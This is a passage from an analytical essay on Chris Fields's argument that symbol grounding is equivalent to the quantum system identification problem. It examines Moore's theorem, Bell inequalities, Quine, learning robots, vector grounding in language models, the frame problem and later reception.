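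Fields is right that the light does not indicate which system it carries information about. But the environment can carry some information about every system without carrying the same amount about each or making equally many copies. Many separate patches of light carry the position of a needle, while the state of an arbitrary collection of atoms need not be copied in a similar way. A defender of quantum Darwinism could treat that difference as a fact about the world, even if no observer confined to one patch could verify it.

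### How much depends on quantum theory

Moore's theorem is classical, and Fields noted in 2016 that classical physics satisfies decompositional equivalence too. Some limits thought of as quantum have classical counterparts. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes another of Moore's results, a machine for which some experiment can distinguish any given pair of states, but no experiment can reveal which state the machine started in. An experiment that separates one pair may destroy the information needed to separate another, much as measuring an electron's position disturbs its momentum.

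Fields went further in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, arguing that Moore's theorem already rules out the same inferences as several famous quantum theorems. One of these is the no-cloning theorem, according to which no physical process can exactly copy an arbitrary quantum state. Moore's theorem prevents anyone from establishing that a copy is exact, because the copy might have further degrees of freedom that nobody has detected. Fields acknowledged that it does not prevent the copying itself.

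The comparison is weaker for Bell's theorem, which concerns correlations between measurements at distant places. If the results depend only on local causes, the correlations must satisfy a certain inequality, but experiments have found correlations that violate it. According to Fields, we should expect this from classical black boxes, since nobody can prove that two parts of a black box are independent. But a world of separate classical machines would satisfy the inequality even if no one inside it could prove that the machines were separate.

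Quantum theory can also help with identification. Fields imagined two distant observers, Alice and Bob, trying to find out whether they are observing two parts of one system. If their results have only classical correlations, an adversary, Charlie, could have produced them by sending instructions to two unconnected systems. Charlie cannot fake a violation of Bell's inequality in this way, so a violation is evidence that Alice and Bob share a single system. It does not reveal all of that system's degrees of freedom. This complicates the 2014 paper's view that entanglement only makes identification harder.

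Much of the impossibility result is therefore the familiar point that finite evidence never singles out one theory. Fields compared it to Karl Popper's view that observation can refute a scientific hypothesis but never establish it. Moore's theorem makes the point exact, and the bounded version specifies how much evidence an assumption about size can replace. But scientists have accepted this kind of uncertainty for centuries without concluding that their words have no definite reference. Decompositional equivalence would be a stronger claim if it meant that even a complete description of the universe would not single out a voltmeter. To establish this, Fields would need to show that the dynamics favour no division over any other, but the cannonball example suggests that they favour some divisions.

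### If minimal quantum theory is wrong

Fields considered what would follow if Bohmian mechanics were correct. In this theory, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides their motion. To tell whether an electron seen now is the one seen earlier, an observer would have to know its path, which depends on every other particle in the universe, so no finite observer could do it. In the 2014 paper, he adds that Bohmian mechanics lets physicists group particles into larger systems however they like, as decompositional equivalence requires. There is still a fact in this theory about which electron is which, and only the grouping of electrons into things like voltmeters is left open.

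The paper says less about theories with a real, random collapse. By its general test, a theory satisfies decompositional equivalence if "tensor product" has its usual meaning in it. This test looks too lenient. The collapse theory of Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber uses ordinary tensor products, but its law of collapse applies to individual particles and gives them nearly definite positions. The dynamics therefore depend on a particular way of dividing up the world. In 2016 Fields accepted that such theories contain physically classical systems, but set them aside because they had no experimental support. If one of them were true, Moore's theorem would still prevent an observer from proving that she had found all of a voltmeter's degrees of freedom, but Fields could no longer argue that all decompositions are physically equivalent.

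## What follows for artificial agents, and how the paper was received

If the argument succeeds, no symbol has a meaning intrinsic to it or to the system that uses it, and this applies to human thoughts as much as to computer programs. In *Equivalence of the Symbol Grounding and Quantum System Identification Problems*, Fields wrote that the meanings people seem to find in their own words can only be "an artifact of how their use is experienced".

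Fields still allows for ordinary reference. The words "that voltmeter" refer to a class of systems that speaker and hearer cannot tell apart by observation, and Fields thinks this is good enough for all practical purposes, including scientific ones.

On this view, people cannot confirm that an object is the same one they observed before. Physicists already accept that individual electrons have no identity they can follow from one detection to the next. Fields extended this to voltmeters, arguing that no experiment can establish that today's reading and yesterday's came from the same instrument. People rarely notice this limit because the brain re-identifies objects automatically, before conscious thought.

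It follows that nobody can rank human words above a machine's on the grounds that only human words have intrinsic meaning. The argument still allows for differences in ability, such as a person being able to pick an apple out of a bowl when a pocket calculator can't.

### Stipulation and Quine

Fields took the result to support the view that symbols have meanings only because somebody stipulates what they mean. If nothing in physics determines how to divide the world into objects, people have to choose a way, and their choice determines what words refer to. But he added that stipulating requires a language whose words already mean something, which leads back to regress and circularity.

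If all meaning comes from stipulation and all stipulation needs meaning, nobody could have started. One way out is to allow shared habits that nobody put into words, as when drivers come to keep to one side of a track without discussing it. Fields called his result consistent with the pragmatic approach that followed Wittgenstein's later work and looks for meaning in how people use words, but he did not develop the point.

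He also connected the result to the work of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In Quine's best-known example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", and the speaker's behaviour fits all three. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

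Fields's ambiguity differs from Quine's because a voltmeter with its leads contains more matter than one without them, while a rabbit and its undetached parts are the same matter. A physicist who had listed every degree of freedom in the rabbit would still not know which of Quine's translations to choose. Solving the quantum system identification problem would therefore leave Quine's problem unsolved, which is a reason to doubt that identifying systems would settle what words mean.

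### Robots that learn from success

Some roboticists count a symbol as grounded to the extent that using it helps a robot succeed at a task. Their robots adjust the links between symbols, sensor readings and movements to improve at the task. Fields pointed out that the experimenter decides what counts as success, so the rewards can pass on the experimenter's own concepts, much as the training examples did in Taddeo and Floridi's objection to PERC.

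Fields's robot on Mars avoids this, because no experimenter judges its success. Suppose the robot has an internal symbol for ground it can drive on. If it applies the symbol to loose sand, it gets stuck and freezes, regardless of what people on Earth mean by "firm ground". Fields thought organisms anywhere are plausibly in the same situation.

In the example, failure can shape the symbols only if there are near misses, or if there are many robots and something copies the survivors, because a robot that dies of its mistake learns nothing from it. Even then, the symbols become only as precise as survival requires. A crust of ice over a hollow might carry the robot a hundred times before it breaks, and until then nothing in the robot's history distinguishes "firm ground" from "crust that has held so far". This is a practical case of systems that an observer cannot tell apart. A human geologist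 could make the same mistake, though with better instruments she would probably make it less often.

### Language models

Philosophers have since asked a version of Harnad's question about language models, which the 2014 paper does not discuss. A language model processes text as lists of numbers, called vectors, and learns to predict what comes next. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), which first circulated in 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that these vectors can be about things outside language.

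Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain, and evolution, learning or training must have selected that state because carrying the information helped the system. A model trained on text can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the text. For the second, they relied mainly on fine-tuning, the further training in which developers reward accurate and helpful answers. If a state survives this training because it helps the model answer questions about uranium correctly, its function is to carry information about uranium.

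More tentatively, they suggested that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict moves in a board game have developed internal states that track the position on the board and influence their next move. On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer. Attaching a language model to a robot that carries out its commands gives the model's words no new reference. Having states with content also doesn't mean that a model understands language or has a mind.

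Fields's point about who defines success applies to fine-tuning too. A person who marks an answer about uranium as accurate uses their own concept of uranium, and if the raters share a false belief, training will reward the model for repeating it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters often know the facts, so the world still influences which answers are rewarded. That seems a fair reply to their own question of whether a model's states have content apart from what interpreters project onto them, but it would not satisfy the zero semantical commitment condition.

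Some newer robot models come closer to the Mars case. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language and records of movement together. Training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that work, though people still set the tasks.

Florin Cojocariu made a similar objection about raters in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, which cites work from 2026 although its journal issue is dated 2023. Cojocariu argues that frogs that snapped at the wrong things went hungry, whereas a language model only has to produce the right words, and its connection to the world comes from the people who judge those words. On this view, grounding begins when an organism encounters things, as a cat does when it tracks a mouse, and language comes later.

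Fields could accept Cojocariu's point about the raters but not the one about the cat. A cat that sees a mouse run behind a box and come out again may treat it as the same mouse, but the cat cannot establish that any better than a physicist can. Cojocariu also argued that no verbal test can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language. This resembles the black-box problem, since more than one kind of machine could produce the same transcript.

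In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad replied to the first version of the argument about vectors and rejected it. He distinguished direct grounding, the ability to recognise and handle the things that words refer to, from indirect grounding, which comes through other words. About 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define the rest of a dictionary, but those words cannot themselves be grounded through definitions. Blind people can learn about colour from other people's descriptions because they have grounded enough words through their own experience. A model that has only text has no such starting set. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad suggested that regularities in language itself that emerge at very large scale may help ChatGPT do so well without direct grounding.

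In the 2023 reply, Harnad was ready to believe that a synthetic robot very different from humans could mean what it says, provided that it acted autonomously and matched human abilities over a lifetime. Fields's result has little bearing on this, because the abilities Harnad asks for are everyday ones.

The result does bear on Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, who concluded that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded. They compared two routes from a person's situation h to a set of propositions. The person can consult and interpret reliable content, or prompt a model and interpret its output. The model's answer is sound if

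P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that an ideally well-informed person could have drawn every proposition in it from the content. Any other proposition in the answer is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. People also have experience, which links h to x(h), the set of possible worlds compatible with their situation. If someone is unsure of the colour of some snow, x(h) might contain one world where it is white and one where it is grey.

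Floridi and colleagues argued that language models lack "unmediated access" to the world. Fields would add that people lack it too, because they depend on finite measurements. If possible worlds differ in every physical detail, no amount of experience will reduce the set of worlds x(h) to one. A model's output would then fail Floridi and colleagues' condition for knowledge, which requires x(h) to contain only the actual world. They could avoid this by treating physically different worlds as one whenever the differences are irrelevant to the question, but that is reference to an equivalence class, which Fields allows. Models would still differ from people in depending on what people wrote rather than on experience of their own.

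### Grounding and the frame problem

Six years after the original paper, Dietrich and Fields reached the same conclusion about grounding without relying on quantum theory. They started from the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969. The problem is how an agent can determine which facts it needs to update after an action. An agent can check everything in a closed world with a finite list of objects and properties, but in an open world its actions may have effects it never sees.

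Dietrich and Fields argued that this problem is equivalent to the halting problem, which asks for a procedure that decides, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists. In their setup, an agent observes one part of its environment but not the rest. They generously assume that it knows its own program. To predict its own next state it must predict its next input, which depends partly on what it cannot observe. The proof has two halves:

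1. Suppose the agent cannot solve the frame problem. Then it cannot deduce the full state of itself and its environment, or the algorithm by which that state changes. It therefore cannot build a procedure that decides whether this algorithm halts, or recognise one that already exists, so it cannot solve the halting problem.
2. Suppose the halting problem is unsolvable. Then, even if the agent knows the full current state, it cannot deduce that its next state is not a halting state. It therefore cannot predict its next state, so it cannot solve the frame problem.

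Dietrich and Fields's argument is not a reduction in the standard sense, because it gives no computable recipe for turning any program and input into a question about the effects of an action. Each half of the argument also has a gap. In the first, the agent lacks information about its environment, but in the halting problem the program and input are given, and the task is to determine whether the program halts. In the second, anyone who knows a machine's program and current state can find out whether it halts at the next step by running it for one step, whereas Turing's result is about whether it ever halts.

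They also used Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program computes a given function. It follows that there is no universal test for programs that solve the frame problem. The theorem does not rule out such programs, just as it does not rule out programs that add two numbers, for which there is no universal test either.

The halting problem can be properly reduced to a stronger version of the frame problem. Suppose the agent's environment contains a computer with unlimited memory, loaded with any program and input, and connected to a lamp that comes on if the program stops. An agent that could always predict whether pressing the start button would ever change the lamp could solve the halting problem. The frame problem is therefore undecidable if it covers all later effects in an unbounded environment. A robot that only needs to know what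 will have changed by tomorrow does not face this obstacle, though it may still lack the evidence it needs.

Dietrich and Fields moved from the frame problem to identification. Suppose that yesterday Alice had a complete description that fitted only her laptop, and that she can tell infallibly whether a laptop fits it. Overnight, somebody may have altered her laptop or made another one match the description. To know that the description still fits only her laptop, she must know what other people's actions have changed, which is the frame problem. Finding out what a noun refers to requires identifying an object, so Dietrich and Fields concluded that grounding is undecidable too.

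This version seems more useful to roboticists than the 2014 argument, because Alice's difficulty is ordinary and doesn't depend on finding every degree of freedom. But "undecidable" is the wrong word for it, because in computer science the term applies to an infinite family of questions that no single procedure can answer in all cases. Alice has a single question, whether this laptop is hers, and she lacks evidence about last night.

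### Later work on agents and meaning

Fields returned to the frame problem with James Glazebrook in *Separability, Contextuality, and the Quantum Frame Problem*. Their quantum version asks whether an action changes the entanglement entropy of the agent's environment. For the state a|0⟩|lamp off⟩ + b|5⟩|lamp on⟩, this quantity is

S = −|a|² log₂|a|² − |b|² log₂|b|²

It is 0 if a or b is 0, in which case the needle and the lamp are not entangled, and it reaches 1 bit if the two outcomes are equally likely. For an environment with many parts, Fields and Glazebrook take the largest value over all ways to split it in two. They argue that no finite agent can measure this maximum, and therefore that no agent can establish that all the effects of its actions stay within one part of its environment.

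Their discussion of Bell experiments comes close to symbol grounding, though their proof does not concern it. Two observers who compare results must assume that they encode and read their messages in the same way, for example by using the same direction as "up". Checking this by sending more messages would require the same assumption.

Fields ended the 2014 paper by asking what must be true of the universe's dynamics for several observers to share meanings, even for practical purposes. In his later work, he treats meaning as something agents assign. In 2020 he and the biologist Michael Levin wrote about how organisms create meaning, and in *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (2022), Fields, Friston and colleagues applied a similar idea to physical systems in general.

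The free energy principle, which began as a theory of the brain, holds that systems that persist behave in ways that limit how surprising their observations are. In the quantum version, an observation gets its meaning from a physical standard that the observer uses, such as a ruler for length. Fields and colleagues argued that any quantum system can be regarded as an observer, and that if it can freely choose what to measure, it is an agent that can assign meanings to the outcomes. A robot could certainly be an agent by this definition, but it seems a stone could be too, so the theory needs something more to explain why only the robot can learn to fetch a cup.

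### Reception and independent arguments

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, lists six works that have cited the 2014 paper in the twelve years since it appeared. The fullest use of the result seems to be in Fields's own paper with Dietrich. The 2014 paper seems to have had little influence, but the low count is not evidence that anyone examined the argument and rejected it. It may have been overlooked because philosophers of language rarely work with POVMs and most physicists have little reason to think about Harnad's dictionary.

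Others have reached similar conclusions independently of quantum theory. A year after Fields, Müller argued that nothing can meet the zero semantical commitment condition. Fields kept the condition and called the problem unsolvable, whereas Müller proposed a different problem, which was to explain what meaning does in behaviour and reproduce this in artificial agents. Müller thus wanted to explain roughly what Fields had accepted as good enough for practical purposes.

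Zhangchi Liu has tried to prove limits on grounding mathematically in two papers, neither of which cites Fields. *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding* (Liu, 2025) models a language as a dictionary with a finite set of directly grounded symbols. A sentence is "groundable" if tracing its definitions leads to at least one of these symbols. Liu then uses a technique from Kurt Gödel to construct a sentence P that is equivalent to "P is not groundable", and argues that the system can prove P although P is not groundable.

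The proof fails. Liu argues that P cannot be groundable because the system would then prove that P is false, which Liu treats as a contradiction. But a system contradicts itself only if it also proves P. P could be a false sentence made of grounded words, like "this sentence contains no English". Liu's later theorem about automated grounding depends on this result.

Liu (2025), in *An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem*, defines grounding as data compression. A program grounds a "world", represented by a string of bits, if it allows a much shorter description of that string. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, so Liu concludes that a fixed system cannot ground almost all possible worlds. But almost all of those worlds are noise, with nothing in them for a word to refer to. An ordinary file-zipping program would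 also pass Liu's test on most long texts, which makes compression a strange test of meaning.

Liu also uses Gregory Chaitin's theorem that a given formal system cannot prove, for any particular string, that its shortest description is longer than a certain limit. Like Moore's theorem, this is one-sided, because someone can show that a short description exists by producing it but may be unable to show that no shorter one exists. Chaitin's theorem does not rule out grounding in Liu's sense, which requires only a short description. Liu notes that every string has a shortest description even though no general algorithm can find it, much as a word might have a ground that nobody can identify.
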